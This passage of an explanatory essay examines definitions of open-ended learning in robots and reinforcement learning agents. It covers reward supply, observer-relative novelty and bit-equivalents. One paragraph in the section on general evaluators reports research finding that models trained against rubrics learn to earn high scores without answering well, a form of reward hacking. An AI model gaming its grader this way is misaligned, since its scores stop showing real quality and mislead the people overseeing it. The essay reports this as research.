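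The group built up actions by searching in simulation for movements with different results, keeping the better of any two with similar results. The search found about 14,500 places where the robot could make a thrown ball land, against about 1,100 for random movements. For a joystick, it found about 15,500 final positions, against 34. Movements from a simulator often fail on a real robot, so the group added a way to correct them. In 50 trials on the real robot, only eight movements needed correcting, and one correction was enough each time. In a simulated test with a much larger mismatch, at most four corrections were enough in 89% of the throwing cases, but in only 31% of the joystick cases.

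Another module comes closest to redescribing actions. It trained a neural network on the stored throws until the network could generate many different throws at the same target. If an obstacle blocked an underhand throw, the robot could try an overhand one, which raised its chance of hitting the target. In a separate simulated test, an agent learning to strike an object learned faster with knowledge extracted from pushing and throwing policies than it did from scratch.

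Doncieux and colleagues call this a partial implementation. They tested the modules in separate experiments and had not built the part that would choose which module to run. They also chose which results counted, such as where the ball landed. In the kitchen, that would be like telling the robot beforehand that lid angles matter, which it should find out for itself.

### Whether new representations are necessary

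Sigaud and colleagues, including Doncieux, later found the 2018 definition unsatisfactory. They agree that ignoring irrelevant information and actions makes a task easier, but think it "in no way obvious" that open-ended learning requires this ability. They also object that such definitions combine many desirable properties, which hides what is specific to open-endedness. They would add redescription later, as one of several properties that make an open-ended learner more capable.

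The DREAM paper itself gives them some support. It describes open-ended learning as an agent's ability to learn a task when the agent's designers know neither the task nor the surroundings, and to transfer experience from one learning session to another. This description doesn't mention building representations, which the paper treats only as a means to these abilities. An agent that did both with one fixed set of inputs and outputs would fit the description.

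Such an agent is possible in principle. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* points out that keeping every state distinct always preserves what an agent needs to predict and maximise reward. Raw camera images can already show whether a clamp is open. *π0.5* (2025) provides practical evidence with a single model that controls robots from images and language. The model put dishes in sinks and items in drawers in three real homes absent from its training data. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that robots from the company Figure completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, against 9% for a model trained without the company's data on human behaviour. However, the designers had tidying and folding in mind, so these results show that one model can cope with new surroundings but not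 that it can cope with unanticipated tasks.

One reply is that the 2018 assumption was only about efficiency, so it allows that a single space could represent every task inefficiently. *The Value of Abstraction* (2019) likewise ties the benefit of abstraction to limits on an agent's space, time and data. A robot that needed 50 years of practice for each new jar would be an open-ended learner only in theory. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the need for abstraction depend on the agent's resources and the difficulty of its tasks, which is awkward if that need is meant to be part of a definition.

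Konidaris (2019) argues in *On the necessity of abstraction* that the only computationally feasible way for a general-purpose robot to learn chess is to build its own representation of the game, similar to the one AlphaZero was given. AlphaZero taught itself chess in about four hours, but its designers gave it the board as an 8 by 8 grid and its actions as legal moves. A robot would get only video and motor controls, and the same position would look different in every light and from every angle. Even networks that learn directly from pixels transform the image into a more useful form before the policy uses it, so their success may come partly from abstraction.

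I think this reply works for abstraction but not for the 2018 framework as a whole.

If a single network can form its abstractions internally, the agent can keep the same input and output spaces for life and never build a separate MDP for each task. Doncieux and colleagues prefer explicit representations because the agent can reuse them and people can inspect them, but neither advantage makes them necessary.

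More recent work shows how much a good abstraction can help. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris, 2026) describes an agent that detects unusually novel events, identifies the few image features that made each one novel, and learns an option for reproducing those features. In the kitchen, its goal would be "clamp open", whatever else was on the counter. A comparison agent had to recreate the whole image, pixel by pixel. The agent with selective goals scored best in all three test environments, including the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In two of the three, the comparison agent did worse than an agent that sought novelty without learning any options, so learning options from a bad representation can be worse than learning none. The successful agent still worked within a single MDP, and in *Montezuma's Revenge* it relied on a ready-made model to divide the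 image into objects.

Sutton's OaK architecture also separates abstraction from the rest of the 2018 definition. The Tech (2026) reports that "open-ended abstraction" is one of OaK's central goals, yet OaK has only one main reward. Someone can therefore believe that an agent must keep forming new abstractions without believing that each task must have its own external reward.

The wire clamp example suggests that an open-ended learner does not need redescription, only a representation that is either rich enough for the tasks it will meet or able to grow. A robot whose designers had fixed its state space as lid angle and wetness could never learn to open the clamped jar, because it could not represent the clamp. A robot that can add features can learn to open it, and so can one that keeps the whole camera image, given enough time.

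## Whether a reward can be supplied for a task nobody anticipated

Even a robot that can represent the wire clamp needs some sign that opening it was the right thing to do. In the example, the sign came from a person pressing "good". Sigaud and colleagues give their objection about unanticipated tasks a single sentence, but much of the case against defining open-ended learning by external reward rests on it. Spelled out, the argument runs:

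1. An open-ended learner meets tasks that its designers did not anticipate.
2. The 2018 definition gives each task its own reward function, which comes from outside the agent.
3. Nobody can write a reward function in advance for a task they have not anticipated.
4. Designers therefore cannot supply what the definition requires.

### What the argument rules out

Both groups accept the first premise. The second is weaker, because the 2018 definition by Doncieux and colleagues requires only that reward values arrive during the task, and leaves the reward function to the agent. The argument therefore rules out a library of reward functions written at design time, which the definition does not require.

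Doncieux and colleagues say that the agent receives external rewards "from these tasks", but this leaves a gap, because a task does not produce a reward signal by itself. Someone or something has to recognise success and turn it into a signal, even for a task that the robot's builders knew nothing about. That signal could come from a person, a bodily need, a general evaluator or the agent itself.

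### New instances and new kinds of task

How much each candidate can do depends on how new the task is. A designer can sometimes write a reward function for an unanticipated task, because a rule with a variable in it can score tasks that nobody listed. For example, the rule "give 1 if the cup is within a centimetre of position g" covers every position on every shelf. Sigaud and colleagues use this type of rule for goal-conditioned agents. They call a problem first-order if all its goals come from one goal space, such as cup positions, and second-order if new goal spaces also keep appearing. One of their first-order examples is counting to ever larger numbers, where the tasks never run out but a designer could write the reward for all of them in one line.

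The premise is much more plausible for second-order problems, but it also raises a problem for Sigaud and colleagues. A new goal space needs a reward function for its goals, and their definition of a second-order problem describes how spaces and goals arise without specifying that function.

Whether a task is of a new kind depends partly on how the designers wrote the reward function. If the kitchen robot's designers wrote its reward for opening jars in terms of lid angle, a jar with an extra-wide screw top is a new instance of a known kind of task, and the rule still works. A jar with a wire clamp is a new kind of task for this rule, since the lid never turns. But if the designers had written "the lid is no longer on the jar", the rule would score the clamped jar correctly, although nobody had thought of clamps. The robot would need a new movement but not a new reward. Checking that a jar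 is still airtight would be a new kind of task for both rules, since neither can score it.

Some researchers use "open-ended" for problems that involve new instances but no new kinds of task. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) applies the term to problems where the set of possible tasks is known during training but nobody knows which of them will matter later. In its experiments, a model is shown videos of agents playing StarCraft and picks the next battle from such a set. The game supplies the reward, so the experiments don't address who could score a new kind of task.

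### A person or a bodily need

A person can reward the robot for the wide lid, the clamp and the airtightness check, as long as they can tell whether it succeeded. But if the robot needs 300 attempts at the clamp, somebody has to watch all of them. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) say in *RoboReward* that this need for human labour has greatly limited the use of reinforcement learning on real robots.

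A bodily need sends its signal whether or not anyone is watching, and it can reward solutions that nobody foresaw. If the robot's charging cable were in a box with a wire clamp, a low battery would give the robot a reason to learn about clamps. Sigaud and colleagues repeat an earlier claim by Baldassarre, a member of the group, that only intrinsic motivations could produce open-ended learning machines. The reasoning is that needs such as hunger reward obtaining resources with a direct benefit, whereas intrinsic motivations reward gaining knowledge that becomes useful later. The claim seems too strong, because in a changing world the same hunger can keep forcing an animal to find new ways to feed itself. But a need cannot replace the household's wishes, since the battery level does not depend on whether anyone gets their plums.

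### A general evaluator

The strongest reply to the argument is a general evaluator, which takes a description of a task and a record of what the agent did, and returns a score. Designers build it before they know the tasks, so a good enough evaluator would provide a reward for a task that nobody had anticipated.

The simplest version is a fixed rule for one task that keeps getting harder. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, used such a rule for a simulated two-legged walker on obstacle courses. At each step the walker receives −100 if it falls, and otherwise

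130 × (distance moved forward) − 5 × (change in body angle) − 0.00035 × (motor torque)

POET makes new courses by altering old ones, and keeps a new course only if the agent from the old one scores between 50 and 300 on it, so that it is neither hopeless nor trivial. When Wang and colleagues trained new walkers from scratch on three very hard courses made this way, the best of five runs scored 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. POET's own walkers passed the 230 needed to solve each course. New instances can therefore require skills that an agent is unlikely to learn without easier instances first. But the task on every course is still walking. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that truly open-ended learning needs environments that change, "including ultimately the reward function".

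A grammar can generate tasks together with their rewards. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, built XLand, a simulated 3D world in which players move coloured objects around. Every goal combines simple conditions, such as "the purple sphere is near the opponent" or "I am holding the yellow cube". A condition φ is 1 when it holds in state s and 0 when it does not. A goal g offers one or more options, each with its own conditions, and its reward is

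r_g(s) = max over options i of [ min over conditions j in option i of φᵢⱼ(s) ]

The formula gives a reward of 1 when every condition in at least one of a goal's options holds. With about 200 conditions, and goals of three options with three conditions each, the grammar yields more than 10¹⁸ goals and 10³⁷ two-player games. Nobody had to write a separate reward function for capture the flag, because the formula supplies one once the goal is written in the grammar. An agent trained on 700,000 other games could play it. The agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks, including all those that people could do. This is a low standard, since one rewarded moment out of 900 is enough.

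A task can have a reward function and still be impossible. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) expresses tasks as reward machines, which change state when particular events happen. For "go to a ball, then go to a red square", the machine changes state when the agent reaches the ball, then gives a reward of 1 when the agent reaches the square. The researchers paired random tasks with random levels of a grid world, and only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable. A task might call for opening a red door in a level with no doors. The group's method, ATLAS, favours pairs on which the agent falls well short of its own best score, which excludes impossible pairs because the agent has never scored on them. On 150 hand-designed test problems, agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while agents trained with ATLAS did much better. When the researchers instead built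 each task from objects present in its level, 83.4% of the pairs were solvable, and agents trained on random pairs matched ATLAS at about 91.6% on the test problems.

Both of these systems have a fixed vocabulary. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) instead uses language models. Given an archive of earlier tasks, a model proposes a new one in English that should be interesting and learnable. A model then writes code for the simulated world, the reward function and a separate check for success. For "run forward", the reward might favour speed, while the check would test whether the robot had passed a certain point. In a run of 200 iterations without any training of agents, the system started from three seed tasks and generated others that included kicking balls at moving targets, delivering objects and operating levers. In a shorter run with training, agents learned 16 tasks and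 failed at 6. The success checks matched human judgements 72.7% of the time.

OMNI-EPIC is a counterexample to the premise that designers must anticipate a task before it can have a reward function. Its designers built a system that writes a reward function for each new task, instead of writing the functions themselves. But the system relies on a simulator, where code can look up the exact position of every object, whereas a real kitchen has no variable that records whether a clamp is open. As Pantè and colleagues point out, OMNI-EPIC needs an environment that it can program.

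Language models can also judge the results themselves. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, trained a model to build web applications on request. For each request, a language model writes a rubric, a list of requirements such as "clicking this button opens the panel", and the training system grades the application against it. An application that fails to run gets at most 0.1. One that runs gets between 0.2 and 1, depending on which requirements it violates and how badly. The model started with a pass rate of 26.85% on a benchmark called MiniAppBench, and the reward made a large difference to how much it improved:

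| Training reward | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| 1 if the application meets every requirement, otherwise 0 | 27.00% |
| Graded, as above | 33.00% |
| Graded, with training focused on the code responsible for faults | 41.25% |

An evaluator may therefore be of little use for learning a hard task if it can only tell success from failure and cannot recognise a near miss.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, describe rubrics as a standard way to train language models on tasks without checkable answers. They warn that a model trained against a rubric for long enough learns to score highly without answering well. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that stronger graders reduced undeserved credit but did not eliminate it, and did not solve the problem when the rubric omitted important kinds of failure. Someone can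 therefore write a rubric for a task the designers did not anticipate, but must still anticipate the ways a model could do it badly.

For the robot with the jar, the evaluator has to judge from camera images. In 2024, Faldor and colleagues found vision-language models, which take images as well as text, too inaccurate for this. Lee and colleagues tested 22 such models on 2,831 recordings of real robots, asking each model to rate the robot's progress from 1 to 5. None excelled across all the tasks. The group also trained its own models on about 45,000 scored recordings. Most existing recordings showed successes, so the group created failures by pairing videos with the wrong instructions or cutting them short. A real robot learned better with rewards from the larger of these models than with those from Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, but not as well as with those from a person. The remaining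 problem seems to be accuracy, which can improve. *RoboJev* (2026) presents a newer open model for judging whether a robot succeeded, but does not test it as a reward for learning.

All these designs leave the individual tasks open, but their designers still had to fix something in advance:

| Work | Source of the reward | Fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One formula for walking | The task, five features of the terrain and their maximum values |
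| Stooke and colleagues | A formula applied to each goal | About 200 conditions, the types of object, the players' controls |
| Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | A reward machine for each task | The events a task can include, four types of object, six colours |
| Faldor and colleagues | Code written by a language model | One physics simulator, a robot with six actions, three seed tasks |
| Jin and colleagues | A language model with a rubric | Rules for writing rubrics and penalising faults, the type of output |
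| Lee and colleagues | A vision-language model | The five-point scale, the training recordings |

POET's formula covers only new instances of walking. A grammar like XLand's could cover the wire clamp if its objects included lids and jars, because "the lid is not on the jar" uses a condition it already has. The grammar could not express "airtight". A language model can take a request in any words, although a camera may not show whether a jar is airtight. The model probably also has an advantage with the clamp, since people have written about such jars and filmed themselves opening them. In that case, people other than the robot's designers anticipated the task. Faldor and colleagues likewise cannot rule out that OMNI-EPIC's environments resemble ones in its models' training data. It is an open question how well these evaluators would judge a task that nobody has described.

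With a general evaluator, the person also has to say "open this jar" only once, and the evaluator judges all 300 attempts. The robot no longer has to infer what it did right from the person pressing "good".

### The agent itself

If nobody states a task, the robot can set its own goal and reward itself for reaching it, as Doncieux and colleagues allow. No designer has to anticipate the goal, but the robot must be able to represent it. Such a reward shows only that the robot reached its own goal, which may not be what the household wanted. A robot that has practised releasing clamps for a goal it set itself might open the jar quickly when someone asks, but it still has to find out that the person is asking for the jar to be opened.

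Sigaud and colleagues describe a compromise, the "teachable" agent, which generates its own goals but lets people influence them through demonstrations, descriptions, instructions or feedback. They expect such an agent to find open-ended learning easier, because it does not have to discover every new goal alone. Someone who shows the robot how to lift the wire gives it a goal that it might never have found. The two groups' positions are therefore closer than the original argument suggests, since a person pressing "good" is also giving feedback.

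## Open-endedness defined by novelty to an observer

Sigaud and colleagues leave reward out of their basic definition, which avoids the question of who supplies each reward. They define open-endedness in terms of a process, its tokens and an observer. A process is anything that generates tokens over time, and a token can be anything. The observer is the person or algorithm that judges whether a token is new, meaning different enough from all earlier ones. An observer considers a process open-ended if, for any time t, the process will generate a token that is new to that observer at some later time t′.

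The number of distinct tokens therefore has no limit. Let N(t) be the number of distinct tokens the observer has counted by time t. By the definition, there is a later time t′ at which N(t′) is at least N(t) + 1. Applying the definition again from t′ gives a time when the count is at least N(t) + 2, and so on. A process with a finite stock of tokens cannot be open-ended, which rules out the robot that keeps moving the cups between two cupboards.

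The definition doesn't require new tokens to appear at any minimum rate. A process would still be open-ended if they arrived on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with the wait doubling each time, even though the twentieth would take more than 1,400 years to arrive.

### Goals, rewards and whole problems as tokens

In evolution, the tokens could be the forms that organisms take. Reinforcement learning (RL) has more candidates. Sigaud and colleagues define an open-ended RL problem as a sequence of RL problems in which an open-ended process generates at least one of these elements: the observations, the actions or options, the transition function, the reward function, or the problems themselves. A problem can therefore be open-ended without new reward functions. For example, if a household always wants its jars open but keeps buying jars that open in new ways, the transition function keeps changing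 while the reward function stays the same. Under the 2018 definition by Doncieux and colleagues, however, every task has its own reward.

For goal-conditioned agents, the tokens are goals. The problem is open-ended if an open-ended process generates the goals, whether that process belongs to the environment, another agent or the agent itself. A reward function still scores the agent's history against its current goal, but the problem is open-ended because the supply of goals is endless.

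Given this freedom, a claim of open-endedness means little unless it specifies which tokens it refers to. If shops release a new kind of jar every month forever, but the robot stopped learning in March, then the jars are open-ended to anyone who can tell them apart, but the robot's skills are not.

### Counting, and approaching a speed limit

Sigaud and colleagues test their definition on two cases they consider trivial. In one, the agent's goal is to count to N, and N keeps growing. In the other, a physical agent has to travel faster and faster, approaching its maximum speed without reaching it. Both are open-ended for an undemanding observer.

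A stricter observer can exclude the speeds. Suppose the robot's top speed is 2 metres per second and its goals are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, each halving the distance to that speed. An observer who treats any two different numbers as different goals never runs out of goals. One who requires a difference of at least a centimetre per second accepts the first seven and none after that. No such threshold excludes counting, because whole numbers don't get closer together as they increase. An older definition, based on complexity instead of novelty, had a similar problem. Under that definition, a system is open-ended if its complexity at any time is exceeded later. *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence* (2016) points out that such systems trivially exist for some measures of complexity.

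Sigaud and colleagues suggest two remedies. An observer could require tokens to be "substantially new" or "interestingly new", but this doesn't define "substantially" or "interestingly", which is the hard part. Alternatively, the problem could be second-order, with an endless supply of goal spaces as well as goals, which would exclude both counting and speeds. But they concede that the goal spaces could also be trivial. For example, a generator could propose positions for one cup, then for two cups together, then for three.

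Wolfgang Banzhaf and others proposed a stricter standard, in which novelty is relative to a model of the system. According to *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, a new instance of something already in the model is only a variation. An innovation changes the model, and a transformation changes the concepts used to build models. Only a system that keeps producing innovations and transformations is open-ended. For most observers, a larger screw-top jar would be a variation and the first wire clamp an innovation. This standard excludes counting, but somebody still has to choose the model. An observer whose model already includes "any device that holds a lid on" would regard the clamp as a variation too.

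Another limitation, which Sigaud and colleagues admit, is that the definition does not require the agent to get better at anything. They call an agent open-ended if it "uses" goals from an open-ended process, so a kitchen robot that adopts a new goal every morning and fails at all of them would qualify. They also say that an agent facing endless new goals obviously has to keep learning, but their own counting example contradicts this. A program that adds one until it reaches N can meet every goal in the sequence without learning anything.

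Experiments also show that novelty can occur without much development. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language-model agents, the agents left behind texts that others could build on. Two conditions had higher rates of novel texts than the standard condition but lower complexity scores (0.63 and 0.60, compared with 0.68). Based partly on how far texts built on earlier ones, *TerraLingua* attributes the extra novelty to noisier generation rather than accumulating culture, and concludes that novelty alone cannot establish open-endedness.

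### Novelty that an observer can learn

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, try to exclude noise by defining novelty in terms of prediction. Their system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs or policies. An observer who has seen the first t artifacts predicts a later one, number T, and a loss function scores the prediction, with a higher loss for a worse prediction. E[ℓ(t, T)] is the expected loss. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

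- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Novelty means that if the observer stops watching at time t, for any future artifact there is a later one that is harder to predict. Learnability means that the longer the observer watches, the better they can predict any future artifact. Hughes and colleagues compare the observer to a research student reading another laboratory's papers. A student who knows only Newtonian mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but each paper they read makes the later ones easier to predict.

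These conditions exclude both of Sigaud and colleagues' trivial cases, at least for an observer who has spotted the pattern. That observer predicts every number or speed exactly, so the loss never rises above zero.

The paper's main thought experiment is a television that shows random noise, known from research on curiosity as a trap for agents that seek surprise. Suppose the screen shows one random number at a time, always from the same distribution with variance 1. The observer predicts each future number as the average of those seen so far, and the loss is the squared error. After t numbers, the expected loss is 1 + 1/t, which is 1.1 after ten numbers and 1.01 after a hundred. The television is learnable because the loss keeps falling as the observer sees more numbers. But it is not novel, because an observer who has seen ten numbers has the same expected loss of 1.1 for the eleventh number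 and for the millionth.

Hughes and colleagues then imagine someone switching the television at intervals to a channel with an arbitrary new distribution. Each switch may surprise the observer, but watching the old channels does not help predict the next one, so this television may be novel but is not learnable. They use the case of the single noisy channel to argue that the language models of 2024, which learned from fixed datasets, were not open-ended for any observer able to model those datasets. They accept that retraining a model on new data, or giving it new material to work with, could change this.

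### Who the observer is

Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that keeps designing new aircraft. A mouse might find the designs novel but could never learn the principles behind them. An alien with vast knowledge of flight could understand every design but would find none of them new. The system is open-ended only for a person studying aerospace engineering, who would find the designs both novel and learnable.

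Hughes and colleagues apply this definition to AlphaGo, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by playing against itself. They regard its successive policies as open-ended for expert players, who are surprised by its moves and can learn from them. The policies would not be open-ended for an oracle that already knew the optimal strategy, because it would find nothing new in them, or for an average player, who would eventually be unable to learn from them.

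Whether a sequence is open-ended also depends on the observer's memory. Someone who reads Wikipedia articles in order of difficulty may find the sequence open-ended until they start to forget. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is will find an article on the chain rule harder, so a longer history does not guarantee better predictions. For practical use, Hughes and colleagues suggest a weaker form of learnability, which requires only that the loss be unlikely to rise as the history grows.

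The observer can also be part of the system. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in games such as the cooking game *Overcooked*. Their method keeps generating partners with whom the agent does badly but could learn to do well. They call the process open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' definition, with the partners as the artifacts and the learning agent as the observer.

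Hughes and colleagues offer two replies to the objection that defining open-endedness relative to an observer makes it merely subjective. The first, which seems right, is that a claim about a particular observer can be tested, for example by measuring how well people predict a system. They also suggest that all "reasonable" observers might eventually agree, if reasonable means predicting in roughly the way of Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that uses every computable explanation of the data, giving more weight to short ones. This second reply would help only if using ideal predictors as observers gave sensible results, and for some simple processes it does not.

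### A running total of coin tosses

Neither paper discusses the following case. Someone tosses a fair coin every minute, adds 1 to a running total for heads and subtracts 1 for tails. The artifacts are the successive totals, which form a random walk with a variance of 1 per step. The observer knows that the coin is fair, so their best prediction of any later total is the current one. With squared error as the loss, the expected loss is the number of tosses still to come:

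E[ℓ(t, T)] = T − t

This grows as T moves further away and shrinks as t approaches T, so the running total meets both conditions. It is open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, even though the observer understood the process completely before it began. The observer learns only the latest total by watching. Once that is known, earlier totals don't improve predictions, so the observer is no better at predicting the total ten tosses ahead after a year than after an hour.

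A defender might answer that a running total does keep reaching new numbers. But a process that never leaves a narrow range can qualify too. Suppose a kitchen starts at 20°C. Every minute, its distance from 20 degrees shrinks by a tenth, and then a coin toss moves the temperature up or down by one degree. The temperature always stays between 10 and 30 degrees. The expected loss is (1 − 0.81^(T−t)) / 0.19, which keeps rising with T towards a limit of about 5.26 but never reaches it. The table compares the expected losses for the two processes with those for the coin tosses themselves, scored as +1 or −1:

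| Artifacts | t = 10, T = 20 | t = 10, T = 30 | t = 15, T = 20 | Open-ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tosses | 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Running total | 10 | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| Kitchen temperature | 4.62 | 5.19 | 3.43 | Yes |

Novelty requires the loss to be higher at T = 30 than at T = 20, and learnability requires it to be lower at t = 15 than at t = 10. The individual tosses fail both tests. Yet the tosses and the running total contain the same information, since anyone with one list can work out the other. Whether the results pass therefore depends on whether they are recorded as individual tosses or as a running total.

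The two definitions also give different results for the kitchen temperature. An observer who distinguishes only whole degrees will see at most 21 different readings, so the process is not open-ended for them by Sigaud and colleagues' definition. It is open-ended by Hughes and colleagues' definition, with squared error on the exact temperature.

Hughes and colleagues give an alternative definition based on compression, where the loss is the number of bits needed to record an artifact given the history. This definition doesn't exclude the running total either. With an ideal code, the average number of bits needed to record the total rises from about 2.2 for five tosses ahead to 2.7 for ten and 3.2 for twenty.

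### Whether the choice of loss can exclude dull processes

Hughes and colleagues leave interest out of their conditions because they think the loss function already represents it. The interesting features of an artifact are the ones the observer has decided are useful to learn about. On this view, someone who finds the running total dull is using a different loss. If they cared only about the individual tosses, the process would not be open-ended for them, though it might be for a gambler who had bet on the total.

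This explains why observers differ, but it gives up much of what the definition was meant to achieve. Learnability was supposed to guarantee that the new information is meaningful to the observer, and squared error is a very common loss. If observers must choose a different loss to exclude dull processes, the two inequalities exclude less than they seem to. An observer also can't switch losses after finding the running total boring, because Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss in advance, without any knowledge of the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's artifacts, invent better ones and declare the system open-ended because of those.

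A more promising fix is to subtract the uncertainty that no predictor could avoid. Hughes and colleagues say that their definition removes the effect of pure chance by taking an expected value. That works for the noisy television, where chance adds the same amount to every loss, but not for the running total, where the effect of chance accumulates with every toss. They also suggest that subtracting an estimate of the chance element from the loss may help in practice. If this subtraction became part of the definition, the running total and the kitchen temperature would both score zero throughout, because their observer already predicts as well as anyone could with the same history. However, for a truly unfamiliar system, nobody knows how well the best possible predictor would do.

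Zhu and Van Roy raise a different objection, which this repair would not address. An agent could produce an endless series of novel, learnable policies without acquiring any information that helps it perform better. They therefore prefer a definition based on information that increases reward.

### Judging an endless process from a finite run

Both definitions concern the whole future, so no finite record can prove that either is met. Sigaud and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly an agent discovers or masters new goals, then extrapolating. The agent is an open-ended learner if the total number of these goals keeps growing, even as slowly as a logarithm, rather than levelling off at a constant.

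These two patterns can be very hard to tell apart. Suppose one robot masters about 60/n new goals in its nth month, and another masters about 60/n^1.1. After a year, the first has mastered about 186 goals and the second about 169, and the two curves have much the same shape. The first robot's total will grow without limit, while the second's will never pass 636. But the first robot would need more than 1,800 years to reach 636, so whether a robot is open-ended in this sense would make little difference to its owner.

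In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a curve is bounded. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) ran a simulation of evolving creatures 20 times, for two million steps each. They tracked the total age of the genes in use and judged by eye whether it was still growing. The total seemed unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in the other eight. No run passed a stricter test, which compared the genes with those in a "shadow" population where births and deaths happened at random, to exclude genes that had survived by luck. They say the result might be different if they tracked individuals or species instead of genes, so the choice of token matters here too.

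Hughes and colleagues also use a weaker term, finitely open-ended, for a system that meets their conditions up to some time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a later version of XLand with 25 billion possible tasks. A person trying to predict what AdA would be able to do next would keep encountering new abilities. Hughes and colleagues put AdA's time horizon at about a month of training, when the novelty starts to level off because the tasks are not rich enough and the agent's network is too small. No system can satisfy the finite definition literally, because among a finite number of future artifacts, one is the hardest to predict, and nothing after it is harder. The definition still makes sense if the loss only has to keep rising until shortly before the horizon. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) takes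 a similarly practical view, calling biological evolution "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales.

In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon accepts that the diversity of any real system has a ceiling, since computers run out of memory and the world has a finite number of atoms. The useful test is whether repeatedly raising these limits keeps raising the ceiling, and anyone who claims that it does should report how far they checked. Geb, a simulated world of evolving agents, was the only system anyone had tested this way. It passed, but the complexity of its agents grew only with the logarithm of the limits. If that trend continued, a population of 6.4 quadrillion would produce agents with at most about 53 active genes, whereas a mouse has about 20,000. Geb may therefore be open-ended in a sense that has little practical use.

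Stepney and Hickinbotham (2024), in *On the Open-Endedness of Detecting Open-Endedness*, think that attempts to quantify open-endedness miss the point. Any measure depends on a model of how the system behaves, and an open-ended system will eventually do something outside that model, which the measure will not detect. They studied eight long runs of Stringmol, an artificial chemistry in which strings of code act on one another and parasites evolve. They found general measures useful at first, but had to develop new ones to analyse particular innovations in the struggle against the parasites. They conclude that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms that produce open-endedness.

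Hughes and colleagues disagree, and think that an outside observer makes measurement possible. However, their rule that the observer must fix the loss in advance leaves them open to this objection, because a loss narrow enough to pick out what matters can become outdated. Suppose an observer of the kitchen robot had decided to score predictions of the lid's angle. When the robot learned to release wire clamps, the lid would not turn, and the observer would record nothing new. The observer could avoid this by predicting every pixel of the camera image, but then reflections and flickering light would count as much as clamps.

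Studying mechanisms instead would not settle the dispute either. In *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024) report more agreement about what open-ended evolution looks like than about what produces it. To identify the mechanisms, researchers still need a way to decide which systems have them. The most workable approach seems to be Stepney and Hickinbotham's own practice of starting with general measures and devising specific ones as new behaviour appears, but it requires an observer who can keep changing what they look for.

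## Open-endedness defined by information that improves reward

Zhu and Van Roy base their definition of open-endedness on how much an agent must learn about its environment to earn more reward. They want to exclude cases like the kitchen robot tapping out a longer tune on the pans every evening, following rules that a listener gradually picks up. The tunes could stay novel and learnable for as long as the robot runs, even if it never opens the jars.

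### Bandits and the bit-equivalent

Their definition applies to bandits, which are reinforcement learning problems without states. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a gambler at a machine with several levers, each with an unknown distribution of payouts. The gambler can exploit the lever that has paid best so far or explore the others in case one is better. Pulling a lever doesn't affect what any lever will pay later.

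Let θ be everything unknown about the environment, such as the average payoff of each action, and let A be the action the agent chooses. The mutual information I(θ; A) measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the agent chooses without any information about θ, and one bit if the choice reveals only the answer to a yes-or-no question about θ whose two answers were equally likely.

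The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is the least information about the environment that a choice must carry to earn at least ρ on average:

B_ρ = inf { I(θ; A) : E[reward of A] ≥ ρ }

For example, suppose a jar opens in exactly one of eight ways, all equally likely, and opening it earns a reward of 1. Guessing earns 1/8 on average and needs no information. The other levels follow from a standard formula:

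| Expected reward | Bit-equivalent |
|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0 bits |
| 1/2 | 0.60 bits |
| 3/4 | 1.49 bits |
| 1 | 3 bits |

According to *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (2014), Stratonovich and Grishanin developed a theory of this trade-off in the 1960s, which gives the highest expected utility achievable with a given amount of information. The bit-equivalent is the inverse, the least information needed to achieve a given expected utility.

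To move from a single choice to learning over time, Zhu and Van Roy convert the expected reward at each step to its bit-equivalent and average the results over the first T steps. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can make this average grow at least in proportion to T. An agent that does so achieves open-ended learning.

### Why most bandits fail

A bandit with eight actions can never be open-ended, because naming one of eight actions takes at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The limit holds however much the agent learns. If payoffs are exact real numbers observed without noise, a single try reveals infinitely many decimal places, which is infinite information, but the agent needs only enough of it to pick an action.

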